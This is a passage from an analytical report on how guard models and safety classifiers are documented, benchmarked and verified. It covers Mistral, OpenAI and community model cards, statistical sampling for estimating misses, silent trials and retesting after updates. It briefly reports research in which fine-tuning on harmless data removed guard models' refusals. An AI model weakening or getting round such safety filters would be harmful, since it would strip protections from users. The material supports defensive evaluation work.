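| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.6 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 72.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.0 | 64.7 | 43.9 |

The ranking depends on the test. NVIDIA's Nemotron comes fourth on ToxicChat and first on RTP-LX, where it beats Mistral's Shieldstral by 16 points. Mistral deserves credit for publishing that unfavorable result. The ToxicChat score Mistral reports for gpt-oss-safeguard is also close to OpenAI's own 79.9.

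Comparisons also depend on the settings used. Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's scores in strict and loose modes, although no adopter can run an average of the two. On ToxicChat, this gives Shieldstral a lead of 8.5 points. Alibaba reports 82.8 for the better mode, which would cut the lead to 1.3 points. The averaging therefore understates how well Qwen3Guard would perform for an adopter who chose the better mode. Mistral discloses the averaging, so readers can correct for it.

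### Claims without a matching test

In its announcement of Shieldstral, Mistral promises a "calibrated safety score". Neither the model card nor the evaluation section of the technical report gives a calibration error, so an adopter can't tell from them whether to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability. Mistral could easily measure calibration from results it must already have, since it had to compute a score for every test item.

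According to two of the three short entries in the limitations section of Shieldstral's card, the model can be less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and very long documents, and its reliability varies with language and subject. Neither entry includes figures, but the technical report has some for languages. F1 on prompts is 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian, while F1 on Indonesian responses is 94.1%. The card lists 12 supported languages, but the report has no separate results for German, Portuguese or Dutch, which presumably fall under "others".

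The report's test on 52 narrow harm categories pairs each violation with a text that breaks a different rule, such as physical violence with kidnapping. Because both texts are violations, the test doesn't measure how often the model flags innocent text that resembles a violation, which an adopter also needs to know.

Mistral states that it held all the test items out of Shieldstral's training data, which consisted of about 45 million samples derived from public datasets. Its description of how it prepared the data doesn't mention a search for near copies of the test items. The model can also learn a dataset's style from the items that remain in training, which Fomin found can inflate results considerably.

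ZJU-Safety's card for DARWIN-Guard has a different mismatch. The developers disguised harmless prompts in the same way as attacks and trained the model to let them through. They say this reduces needless blocking. Testing this claim would require new harmless prompts that are also disguised, but the card's harmless test items are all ordinary text, such as quiz questions and news stories. The training may well have worked, but the card's results don't show whether it did.

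### A detailed card with weak evidence

The developer urtho built *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1* to flag image-generator prompts that ask for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The model card states the intended use and lists what is out of scope, including long documents, images and any language outside a list of 16. It also warns adopters to combine the model with image scanning and human review rather than rely on it alone. This is a better statement of intended use than either large company provides. Mistral's list of uses for Shieldstral, for example, is open-ended, closing with "And more…".

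The card also gives a threshold for each version of the model, with the number of errors.

| Version | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7 | 6 | 99.42% | 99.50% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 5 | 100% | 99.58% |

The test set had 4,633 prompts, and the error counts imply that about 1,200 of them were harmful. Catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.3%. For the full-precision version, the interval for the miss rate is 0.3% to 1.2%.

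These intervals apply only to prompts like those in the test set. urtho had several language models generate about 80,000 prompts, removed near duplicates, and split the rest into training and test sets. Real offenders may use slang or code words that a language model wouldn't produce. The models also refused 10–25% of the requests to write harmful examples, so the collection may lack the types of prompt they refused most often. urtho's near-perfect scores could fall on prompts from other sources, as Fomin's did, and the card doesn't indicate by how much.

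Precision would also be lower in use. The model flagged six of roughly 3,400 harmless prompts, or 0.17%. If one prompt in 1,000 asked for CSAM, only about 36% of its flags would be correct, compared with 99.5% on the test set. Actual precision might be higher than 36%, because many of the harmless test prompts involve children or legal adult content, which are harder to judge than a request for a picture of a mountain.

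The card has several inconsistencies. urtho recommends the 8-bit version in one place and suggests the full-precision version in another. The card offers a higher threshold of 0.984 for adopters who want no false alarms, but the 99.92% precision it lists for that threshold implies one false alarm. The languages in the training data description total 15, but the rest of the card gives 16.

The card also attributes the differences between the compressed and full-precision versions to noise, although compression turned all seven misses into correct flags and created no new misses. If seven verdicts had changed at random, all seven would have gone the same way only one time in 64. The change improved results in this test, but it suggests that compression pushed scores towards "unsafe", which might produce more false alarms on other material.

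An adopter can find these problems only because urtho published the counts and thresholds. A card that reported only an accuracy of 99.7% would have been less useful, even though it would have looked more consistent.

### Which version did the developer test?

Adopters often run a compressed or converted copy of a guard model made by someone other than the developer. In its model card, Mistral gives instructions for compressing Shieldstral to various sizes and invites users to try them, but it reports no results for any of the compressed versions.

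People who publish converted copies sometimes document them better. The card for majentik's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B-MLX-4bit* gives the exact revision of Mistral's files used and the version of the conversion software. It also states that this copy can't read images, which an adopter would need to know before using it on a photo-sharing site. The card for *Shieldstral-1.0-3B — INT4*, another 4-bit copy, warns that compression can change a borderline verdict and recommends a larger version to anyone who uses the score. The card for montevive's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX* reports measurements showing that compression widened the gap between languages.

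According to the card for *picoguardian v3*, a small community model, an earlier 8-bit version gave constant output on some graphics cards. If that output is always "safe", the filter passes everything and can appear to work until someone sends a harmful message. The developers marked the version as superseded and told people not to use it, but it remains in the project's history, where an old installation script could still retrieve it.

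DARWIN-Guard's card has a similar but smaller problem, in that its sample code loads the model from a different account than the one that hosts the card. The two copies may be identical, but an adopter who runs the code as written cannot be sure of getting the model that produced the results.

Version names matter even more for online services, because the developer can replace the model without the adopter noticing. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists its text and image moderation model under a dated name, Omni-moderation-2024-09-26. An adopter can record that name with its own test results and repeat the tests when the name changes.

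### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects CSAM in images, including AI-generated ones, with a model card. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first published for a classifier of this type. ROOST develops open-source safety tools and offered the classifier through one of them from the day it was released, so it has an interest in the classifier's success.

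Websites find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. New images have no fingerprint, so a classifier has to estimate whether they show abuse. OpenAI provides its classifier free to organisations it has vetted, but only as an online service, so adopters can't download the weights and test the model in private. They can't build a test set either, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. The model card therefore matters more than it would for an ordinary text filter, which adopters can test with prompts they write themselves.

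OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The card reports an offline evaluation on a fixed set of images and an online evaluation on images that users uploaded. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. One likely reason is that abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in the fixed set.

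In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flag from the new classifier is therefore about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 = 1.9). How much the number of false alarms falls depends on how accurate the old tool was. For every 1,000 images that the old tool flagged, the new one flags 520:

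| Correct flags from either tool | False alarms, old tool | False alarms, new classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 470 | 51% |
| 200 | 800 | 320 | 60% |
| 400 | 600 | 120 | 80% |

Halving the number of flagged images is a real benefit because reviewers have to look at every one, and this work can harm their mental health. But the comparison doesn't measure how much abuse both tools miss. The reduction in flags would be the same whether each tool found 200 of 220 abusive images or 200 of 1,000. Measuring misses in live traffic would require people to check a sample of the images that neither tool flagged, and that sample would have to be very large because abuse is so rare.

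### What the partner tests measure

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of result. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure covers only the classifier's most confident verdicts, so precision over all its flags is probably lower. But 72% may understate precision for the high-confidence flags, because a correct flag on an already known image would not count as new.

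At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Bans are a weaker measure because a company may ban someone for a different violation or leave an account open while it investigates. The third company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. Of the three results, only this one measures sensitivity, and it covers a single type of material.

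The results are useful because they come from outside OpenAI and from three different services, but they can't be averaged or compared with one another. An adopter planning its review team would learn most from fal's 72%, provided it used the same confidence level as fal and had similar users.

### Lower detection for images of Black children

OpenAI also reported results by estimated age, race and sex, which Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examine in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged "Black", roughly 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

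Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless very few test images had that tag. The 95% interval would run from 52% to 70% with 100 such images and from 58% to 64% with 1,000, both well below 84.5%.

The cause is less clear. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, or the images in that group may differ in other ways, such as the children's ages or the photo quality. OpenAI could separate these explanations by comparing groups within the same age range and image type. Rodriguez and colleagues also object to the use of US racial categories, which don't measure the physical appearance that an image classifier responds to. Results by skin tone might locate the problem more precisely.

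Lowering the threshold would catch more images in every group but also cause more false alarms, and it probably wouldn't fully close the gap between groups. An adopter who knows about the gap can send more borderline images to reviewers or add a second detection method. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

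Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that developers can sometimes reduce such gaps with better training data. A version of its text moderation model tended to label sentences as hateful because they mentioned a demographic group. OpenAI trained it on pairs of sentences generated from the same templates, some about people and some about random objects. With 69,000 added examples, average precision on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, and the bias fell somewhat. Nobody can generate abuse images for training this way, so progress on the image classifier will depend more on what NCMEC and similar bodies can supply.

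### How the card compares

The next table applies the same criteria to OpenAI's card. It includes only the rows that can be filled in from the card's section headings (OpenAI, 2026) and the accounts by ROOST, Newsroom America, and Rodriguez and colleagues.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Describes intended uses and how to fit the classifier into a child-safety system |
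| Label source | Yes | Defines its categories and uses material from past NCMEC cases |
| Error rates by category | Partial | Separates photographs from AI-generated images |
| Threshold guidance | Yes | Gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall |
| External data | Partial | Adds live uploads and partner tests, but past cases supplied both training and offline test images |
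| Training overlap | Partial | Has a section on removing duplicates |
| Subgroups | Yes | Reports results by age, race and sex |

This evidence is stronger than that in any of the four cards in the first table, especially on subgroups and real use. None of the four includes a test on live traffic, although OpenAI and Mistral both sell services that they could use to run one.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise the detail on precision and recall and especially value the sections on evaluation and limitations. They credit OpenAI with making the racial gap in detection visible, but they also expect it to investigate the causes and show an improvement. Other developers of CSAM classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better or worse on the same groups. Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and J. Nathan Matias, who co-wrote the article, had called for this kind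 of card seven months earlier, and François is the founding president of ROOST. Their praise may reflect these ties, which makes their criticism of the detection gap more credible.

### Why developers publish so little

OpenAI's card also shows a risk of openness, since Rodriguez and colleagues paid the most attention to its worst figure. They acknowledge that companies worry about criticism and even legal liability, but reply that hiding a weakness doesn't make it go away. Hiding it doesn't protect the children affected, but publishing it still leaves the company with legal risk. A developer that publishes a gap may have to explain in court why it released the product anyway, which a competitor that never measured the gap would not have to do. François and colleagues describe a related problem: no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect results, because readers will have nothing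 to compare them with.

Companies also fear that disclosure would help attackers. François and colleagues respond with a principle from computer security: secrecy is a poor defence on its own because attackers find weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of protection, so that getting past one isn't enough. How far this argument applies depends on what a developer would reveal. An attacker could use recall figures for each harm category to choose which category to try first, but would need something more specific, such as a list of phrases that reliably fool the model, to learn how to write a prompt that works. Secrecy also protects an online service more than a downloadable model, which attackers can test as often as they like on their own computers.

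In child safety, restricted data is the strongest reason for limited reporting. Few organisations may legally hold abuse images, reliable labels need experts, and offenders' methods keep changing. François and colleagues reply that developers can still report the tests they have run, describe the test data as far as the law allows, and state the limits of their measurements. OpenAI's card is evidence that this is possible, at least for a company that can arrange access through NCMEC, which a smaller developer may not be able to do.

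A lack of competition may be the main reason documentation isn't better. According to François and colleagues, fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new abuse images, and two products, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, account for most of the use that platforms have disclosed. Customers can't easily insist on better documentation because they have few alternatives and switching is expensive. François and colleagues also say that buyers usually can't find out whether a classifier learned from confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible.

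These explanations fit text filters much less well, because many companies compete, the test sets are public, and the weights of many models are free to download. Developers of text filters publish more results, but mainly the kind that helps them win comparisons. An F1 score half a point above a rival's is useful in an announcement, and a confidence interval might show that the difference could be due to chance. Publishing intervals, counts and false-alarm rates would give attackers no new information and require no restricted data, and developers can calculate all three from the results they used to compute F1.

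## Verifying a guard model before and after adoption

Even a complete model card describes how a guard performs on the developer's material. An adopter still has to find out how it performs on the adopter's own traffic, and can do so in six steps:

1. Confirm that the files and settings are the ones the developer tested.
2. Read the developer's claims and pick out those that matter for the intended use.
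3. Set acceptance limits before seeing any local results.
4. Run the guard on a labelled set of local messages.
5. Run it silently on live traffic, so that it records verdicts but blocks nothing.
6. Decide whether to adopt it, restrict its use, change a setting and test again, or reject it.

### What US law requires of laboratories

Under 42 CFR 493.1253, a US laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test without modifying it only has to show that it can match the manufacturer's main claims. If the laboratory modifies the test, it has to establish the test's performance itself.

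| Characteristic | Unmodified test | Modified test | Nearest equivalent for a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the claim | Establish | Sensitivity and specificity on local messages |
| Precision | Match the claim | Establish | Same verdict on repeated runs |
| Reportable range | Match the claim | Establish | Lengths, languages and formats it can handle |
| Normal values | Check that they suit local patients | Establish | Flag rate on ordinary local traffic |
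| Analytical sensitivity | – | Establish | Detection limit |
| Analytical specificity | – | Establish | Interference and harmless lookalikes |

The stricter rule also covers tests that the FDA hasn't cleared and tests whose manufacturer provides no performance figures. The FDA doesn't clear guard models, so the rule, taken literally, would cover all of them. A more practical reading is that an adopter can do the shorter check when the developer has published good evidence for the same use, and otherwise has to gather the missing evidence itself.

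Fine-tuning a guard, giving it a new policy or using it in a new language all count as modifications. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) retrained three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of everyday instructions and answers. Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful test prompts before retraining and none after. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. These results probably exaggerate the danger to a careful adopter, because the examples taught the guards to answer questions rather than classify them, and the researchers counted refusals by keyword although guards normally output a verdict. Chu and colleagues improved Llama Guard 3 by retraining it on labelled Taiwanese messages. Either way, a retrained guard needs its own test, because the original model card no longer describes it.

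A change of policy can do as much damage. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image guards on one of five policies and tested them on all five. A guard trained on the policy at one end of the scale learned to call everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Rewriting a policy prompt is a milder change than retraining, but the adopter can't know its effect without testing. Pakzad (2026) argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that guards need separate evaluation in each language and context, which is consistent with the large gaps that Khan and colleagues found between English and Igbo.

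### Files, claims and limits

The adopter should record the exact revision of the weights, the compression format, the prompt template, the policy text, the threshold and the version of the serving software. It can then rerun a public test for which the developer reported a score. If the developer's F1 was 84% and the local copy scores 60%, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the installation. A matching score shows only that the guard is running as the developer intended.

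Published results are more relevant when they come from a domain similar to the adopter's. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains and found that each had strong and weak domains, but results were fairly consistent within a domain. For example, a guard that did well on private messages tended to do well on community posts too. A gaming forum can therefore learn something from tests on other social media, but much less from tests on legal documents.

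Buyers need to set limits before they see the results, because almost any figure looks acceptable to someone who has already spent a month installing the guard. The school with the homework chatbot might decide to reject a guard that misses 16 or more of 100 self-harm messages, or that flags more than ten of 2,000 ordinary ones. It should also decide what to do if the result is too uncertain to apply these limits, such as collecting more messages.

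### How many harmful messages does the local set need?

Suppose the developer claims a sensitivity of 90%, and the adopter wants to notice if it is really 80% on local messages. With a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a guard that meets its claim, and an 80% chance of catching one that has fallen to 80%, the number of harmful messages needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

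This treats the developer's 90% as exact. If the developer measured it on a small test set, the adopter is comparing two uncertain figures and needs about 200 messages. The next table shows how the size of the local set affects the decision.

| Harmful messages tested | Reject if the guard misses | Chance of rejecting a guard at 90% | Chance of rejecting a guard at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
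| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4% | 99% |

These numbers apply to each harm category that has its own limit. A school that wants separate results for self-harm, weapons and bullying needs about 100 messages for each.

Harmful messages for testing a guard model are hard to find. If 0.8% of messages are harmful, someone would have to read about 12,500 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. Adopters can instead use user complaints, moderators' past decisions and messages written for the test. They shouldn't rely on messages the guard flagged, because those exclude any harmful messages it missed.

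### Running the guard silently

In medicine, a silent trial runs an AI model on real patients as they arrive but hides its predictions from the doctors. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. In the silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, and its AUC fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

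The model did worse on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while its training images were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. No test on stored JPEGs would have revealed the format problem, and a guard model could fail in the same way if the live system adds a header or cuts off long messages.

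Kwong and colleagues set their threshold beforehand, aiming for 90% sensitivity, and checked the results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group they could measure. But the 100% sensitivity for girls was based on only six blocked kidneys, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%. Subgroup checks on a guard model will often rely on similarly few cases.

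Silent trials have no agreed length or design. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, reports that methods vary widely and that formal guidance is lacking. A trial of a guard model should at least cover weekdays and weekends, and a school should avoid running it only during holidays. Any existing filter should stay on. A silent trial can't measure evasion, because nobody tries to get around a filter that isn't blocking anything.

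### Estimating misses when harm is rare

The silent run gives the adopter a flag rate and the flagged messages to check. Misses are harder to count because they are among the unflagged messages, which nobody had a reason to read.

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers have to label a random sample of unflagged messages as well as flagged ones. For example, if the guard flags 3,000 of 200,000 messages, reviewers also have to label a random sample of the other 197,000.

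| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Harmful in total (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 300 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 197,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 394 |

The guard caught about 1,200 of an estimated 1,594 harmful messages, a sensitivity of 75%. But the estimate of 394 missed messages is based on only two harmful messages found in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. The exact 95% interval for two in 1,000 is 0.02% to 0.72%, or between about 48 and 1,420 missed messages. Sensitivity could therefore be from 46% to 96%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged messages.

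Someone who forgot to scale up the samples would divide 120 by 122 and report a sensitivity of 98%. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive check than those who test negative. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which doctors biopsy 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan but only 40 of 400 with a normal one. The scan's sensitivity is 91% among the biopsied patients, but 57% after scaling up to all 500 patients.

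Scaling up removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. In the same example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the biopsies had found two missed cancers and 87% if they had found one. An adopter who labels only flagged messages cannot make this correction at all, because they have not checked any unflagged messages for misses.

Labelling mistakes also matter more than usual. If an AI labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, one of the two "misses" in the sample of 1,000 is probably a mistake. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a standard correction:

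true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

where f is the labeller's false-alarm rate and r its sensitivity. With f at 0.1% and r at 90%, a measured share of 0.2% becomes 0.11%. The number of missed messages falls from 394 to about 219, and the guard's sensitivity rises from 75% to 85%. People should therefore check the AI's labels, including a random selection of its "harmless" ones.

### Sampling by score band

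Random sampling wastes most labels on obviously harmless messages. A better method is to sort the unflagged messages into bands by risk score, label a higher proportion of messages in the riskier bands, and scale up the results from each band separately. In this invented example, the bands contain the same 394 missed messages as before.

| Risk score | Unflagged messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Labelled |
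|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 280 | 14% | 150 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 78 | 0.5% | 250 |
| Low | 180,000 | 36 | 0.02% | 600 |

Dividing 1,000 labels this way gives a standard error of about 137 for the estimated number of misses, compared with about 278 for 1,000 random labels. Random sampling would need more than 4,000 labels to match the banded sample's precision.

The estimate can be fair even if the scores are inaccurate, because people still decide which messages are harmful. Poor scores only make the method less efficient. Ideally, the scores should come from a model other than the guard, since the harmful messages that the guard scores as least harmful would fall in its own lowest band. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, used a separate classifier to sort online comments that a simple keyword filter had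 let through, which reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. They recommend bands with equal numbers of messages and a small pilot sample to find which bands need the most labels.

Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues work, uses a continuous version of the same idea. An item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and the number of times people saw it, and a small constant gives every item some chance. Each selected item counts in inverse proportion to its chance, so an item ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. With the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Giving the risk score too much influence can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the score made the interval nearly three times as wide as using the score itself.

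Dividing messages into score bands still leaves misses in the lowest band hard to estimate. In the example, reviewers who labeled 600 messages from that band would usually find no harmful ones. That result is compatible with a harmful rate of up to 0.5%, or 900 missed messages in a band of 180,000. To rule out more than 100 misses, reviewers would have to label about 5,400 messages and find no harmful ones. That may be worth doing once before adoption if a miss could cause serious harm.

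### Signs of failure

To judge a guard's flag rate, the adopter first needs to calculate the expected rate from the claimed error rates and the likely share of harmful messages. For example, if a guard has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and 0.8% of messages are harmful, it should flag about 1.2% of traffic. An observed rate of 1.5% is close enough to that figure not to be a concern, but a rate of 10% would be.

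| Sign | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The guard flags everything or nothing | Template, file format, and the code that reads the verdict |
| The flag rate is several times the expected figure | Threshold, and categories the adopter doesn't need |
| Many outputs contain no readable verdict | Template, and the length of the messages |
| Errors are concentrated in one language or group of users | The developer's results for that group, then the threshold for it |
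| Results are good on public test sets and poor on local messages | Differences in policy or style, then contamination |
| The flag rate jumps overnight | Software updates, then a news event or an organised attack |
| Flags are steady but users report more missed harm | New slang or a method of evasion |

If the adopter changes the threshold or the policy to fix a problem, it needs fresh messages for the next test.

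### Retesting after a change

Laboratories have to recheck a test when a new batch of chemicals arrives, even if the product name is the same. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) advises comparing the new batch with the current one before switching. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when a hospital laboratory in Nanjing skipped this check for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The two control samples gave nearly the same readings as before, so the test appeared to be working. But when the laboratory ran 20 patients' samples with both batches, results from the new batch were 34% higher on average.

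Staff noticed because several results didn't match the patients' symptoms. The median for the 360 patients tested that day was 102, compared with daily medians of 61 to 70 in the previous month. The laboratory repeated the tests with the old lot before sending out any results. It normally runs five patients' samples with both lots and accepts the new lot only if at least four agree within a limit set beforehand. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* similarly advises using at least three fresh patient samples rather than control material alone.

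The adopter should keep a set of real local messages, many of them borderline, and run it through the old and new versions of the guard model. A few blatant test prompts would have the same weakness as the Nanjing controls.

Suppose the test set has 400 harmful and 1,600 harmless messages. After an update, the guard misses 22 harmful messages that it used to catch and catches six that it used to miss. Sensitivity has fallen by four percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If false alarms also fell by 16, overall accuracy would be unchanged. An adopter who had set a three-point limit on loss of sensitivity would reject the update.

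The amount of retesting can depend on the change.

| Change | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| Serving software or hardware | Saved messages on both versions |
| Quantization | The same, with results for each category and language |
| Prompt template | The same, and a new check of the threshold |
| New weights from the developer | The whole procedure, including a silent run |
| Fine-tuning, new policy or new language | Everything required for a modified test |

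Compressing a model can change several percent of its decisions, while changing the serving software usually affects less than 1%, but serving software changes much more often. *Catching poor LLM performance and accuracy before deployment* (Miyai, 2026) reports that the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, average 64 code changes a day and publish a release about every two weeks. An adopter that installs every release automatically therefore changes the software running its guard about 26 times a year. It is safer to stay on one version and choose when to update.

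US rules also forbid laboratories from mixing parts from different lots of a kit unless the manufacturer allows it. The equivalent mistake with a guard model is to run new weights with the previous release's prompt template. If an update causes problems, the adopter can change one part at a time to find the source. The Nanjing laboratory did this with the two chemicals in its kit and traced the error to one of them.

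### Watching for drift

A guard's performance can also change without the guard being modified, because users, slang and attacks change. US laboratories must run a positive and a negative control each day they use a yes-or-no test, and must recheck a test's calibration at least every six months. Similarly, an adopter can send a known harmful message and a known harmless one through the whole live system every day. This quickly catches a guard that has started to let everything through, but not a gradual decline.

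The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor, as the daily median was in Nanjing. With about 3,000 flags a month, a change of more than 5% from one month to the next is unlikely to be chance. If sensitivity fell from 75% to 65% and nothing else changed, there would be about 160 fewer flags a month, a drop just large enough to detect. If the number of harmful messages doubled while sensitivity halved, the flag rate wouldn't change, and only regular labelling of unflagged messages would reveal the problem.

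Pinterest labels a sample every day and compares weekly averages. If h is the half-width of the daily 95% interval and θ is the usual share of harmful views, the smallest change it can reliably detect is about

0.76 × h / θ

so a daily interval of ±10% of the usual level reveals weekly changes of about 8%. This is a best case, because it assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, nearly all from an AI model, and most adopters couldn't afford that. They could label a few thousand messages every six months and after any warning sign.

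When Pinterest's system raises an alert, the AI model relabels the same items, and experts check the ones that affected the result most before the team treats the change as real. The labelling model can drift too, so Pinterest keeps to one version where possible and tests it against expert labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how the company also uses those expert labels to manage policy changes. Without them, a new definition of harassment could look like a sudden rise in harassment.

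### Privacy and reviewer welfare

Labelling live traffic means reading messages that people may have thought were private. Pinterest's labellers see the content without the user's identity, and the company restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. Its labels never lead to action against a user. Private chats are more sensitive than posts on Pinterest, and removing names may not be enough to protect a pupil who describes a family or an illness. The school should tell pupils and parents about the checks and sample no more messages than the estimate needs. If an outside company's AI model does the labelling, the school also has to ask what that company does with the messages.

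The school can't adopt Pinterest's rule against acting on labels, because if a reviewer finds a message from a pupil who is planning suicide, someone has to respond, even while the guard is only running silently. The school needs to arrange this response before labelling starts, and reviewers need to read self-harm samples within hours rather than at the end of the month.

Reviewers need protection as well. Pinterest has AI models do most of the labelling and gives the rest to trained professionals with access to support. Sampling by risk score protects users' privacy because reviewers read far fewer messages, but it exposes reviewers to more harmful material. In the earlier example, the 1,000 messages chosen by score band would contain about 22 harmful ones, nearly three times the roughly eight in an equally precise random sample of more than 4,000. An adopter can reduce the burden by rotating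 reviewers, blurring images by default and letting reviewers opt out of particular categories.

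## Who should supply the evidence and how much to require

The school with the homework chatbot can measure how many pupils' messages a guard flags, but only the developer knows whether it trained the guard on public test items. Neither is well placed to rank the guard against competing guards, because the school lacks the time and the developer has a product to sell.

### Dividing the work

| Party | Evidence that only this party can produce | Reason |
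|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training sources, overlap with test items, number of versions tried before release | Outsiders never see the training data or the rejected versions |
| Independent evaluator | A comparison of rival guards on the same private items, whoever wins | A developer chooses what to test and what to publish |
| Adopter | Share of harmful messages in its traffic, errors in the live system, cost of each error | Nobody else has the traffic or knows what a flag leads to |

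Anyone with a copy of the guard could do other studies, such as finding its detection limit or testing it on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. The developer should do them because one published study serves every adopter. If 500 adopters each spent 40 hours on the same study instead, they would spend 20,000 hours in total.

### Antibody tests sold without review

In 2020 the United States let companies sell blood tests for COVID-19 antibodies first and checked many of them later. On 16 March the FDA allowed sales without its authorisation if the company had validated the test, notified the agency and stated in test reports that the FDA hadn't reviewed it. Shah and Shuren explain in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency wanted early data on how far the virus had spread. It meant to limit the tests to laboratories with the expertise to judge them, and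 several such laboratories validated a kit themselves before using it.

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, and the number reached 164 by the end of April, according to Fierce Biotech. Some falsely claimed FDA approval. Government laboratories then began testing kits on panels of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. The table gives five of the results listed on openFDA, the agency's public data site. The fourth column is calculated assuming that 5% of people have antibodies.

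| Test | Positive samples detected | Negative samples passed | Positive results that would be correct (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Architect | 27 of 30 | 80 of 80 | 100% (46–100%) | Authorised |
| BTNX | 30 of 30 | 78 of 80 | 68% (35–88%) | Withdrawn by maker |
| Chemtron | 20 of 30 | 79 of 80 | 74% (28–95%) | Removed from FDA list |
| ChemBio | 23 of 28 | 65 of 80 | 19% (11–29%) | Authorisation revoked |
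| Genobio | 24 of 30 | 61 of 80 | 15% (9–23%) | Withdrawn by maker |

ChemBio's test had an FDA authorisation at one point, so official approval did not guarantee accuracy. The panels were also small. Abbott's test gave no false positives on the 80 negative samples, but the interval still allows for more than half of its positive results to be wrong.

On 4 May the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation with their validation data, and recommended minimum sensitivity and specificity. Westgard and Westgard note that the new guidance asked for more patient specimens and more cross-reactivity testing but still put little emphasis on the detection limit. Laboratories that wanted evidence on the detection limit had to produce it themselves.

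By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 COVID-19 antibody tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert. FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote in an editorial that the March 2020 policy, which allowed tests to be sold without review, "was flawed" and that they would not allow such sales again. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) quotes their other main lesson, that governments should set up independent testing before an outbreak begins.

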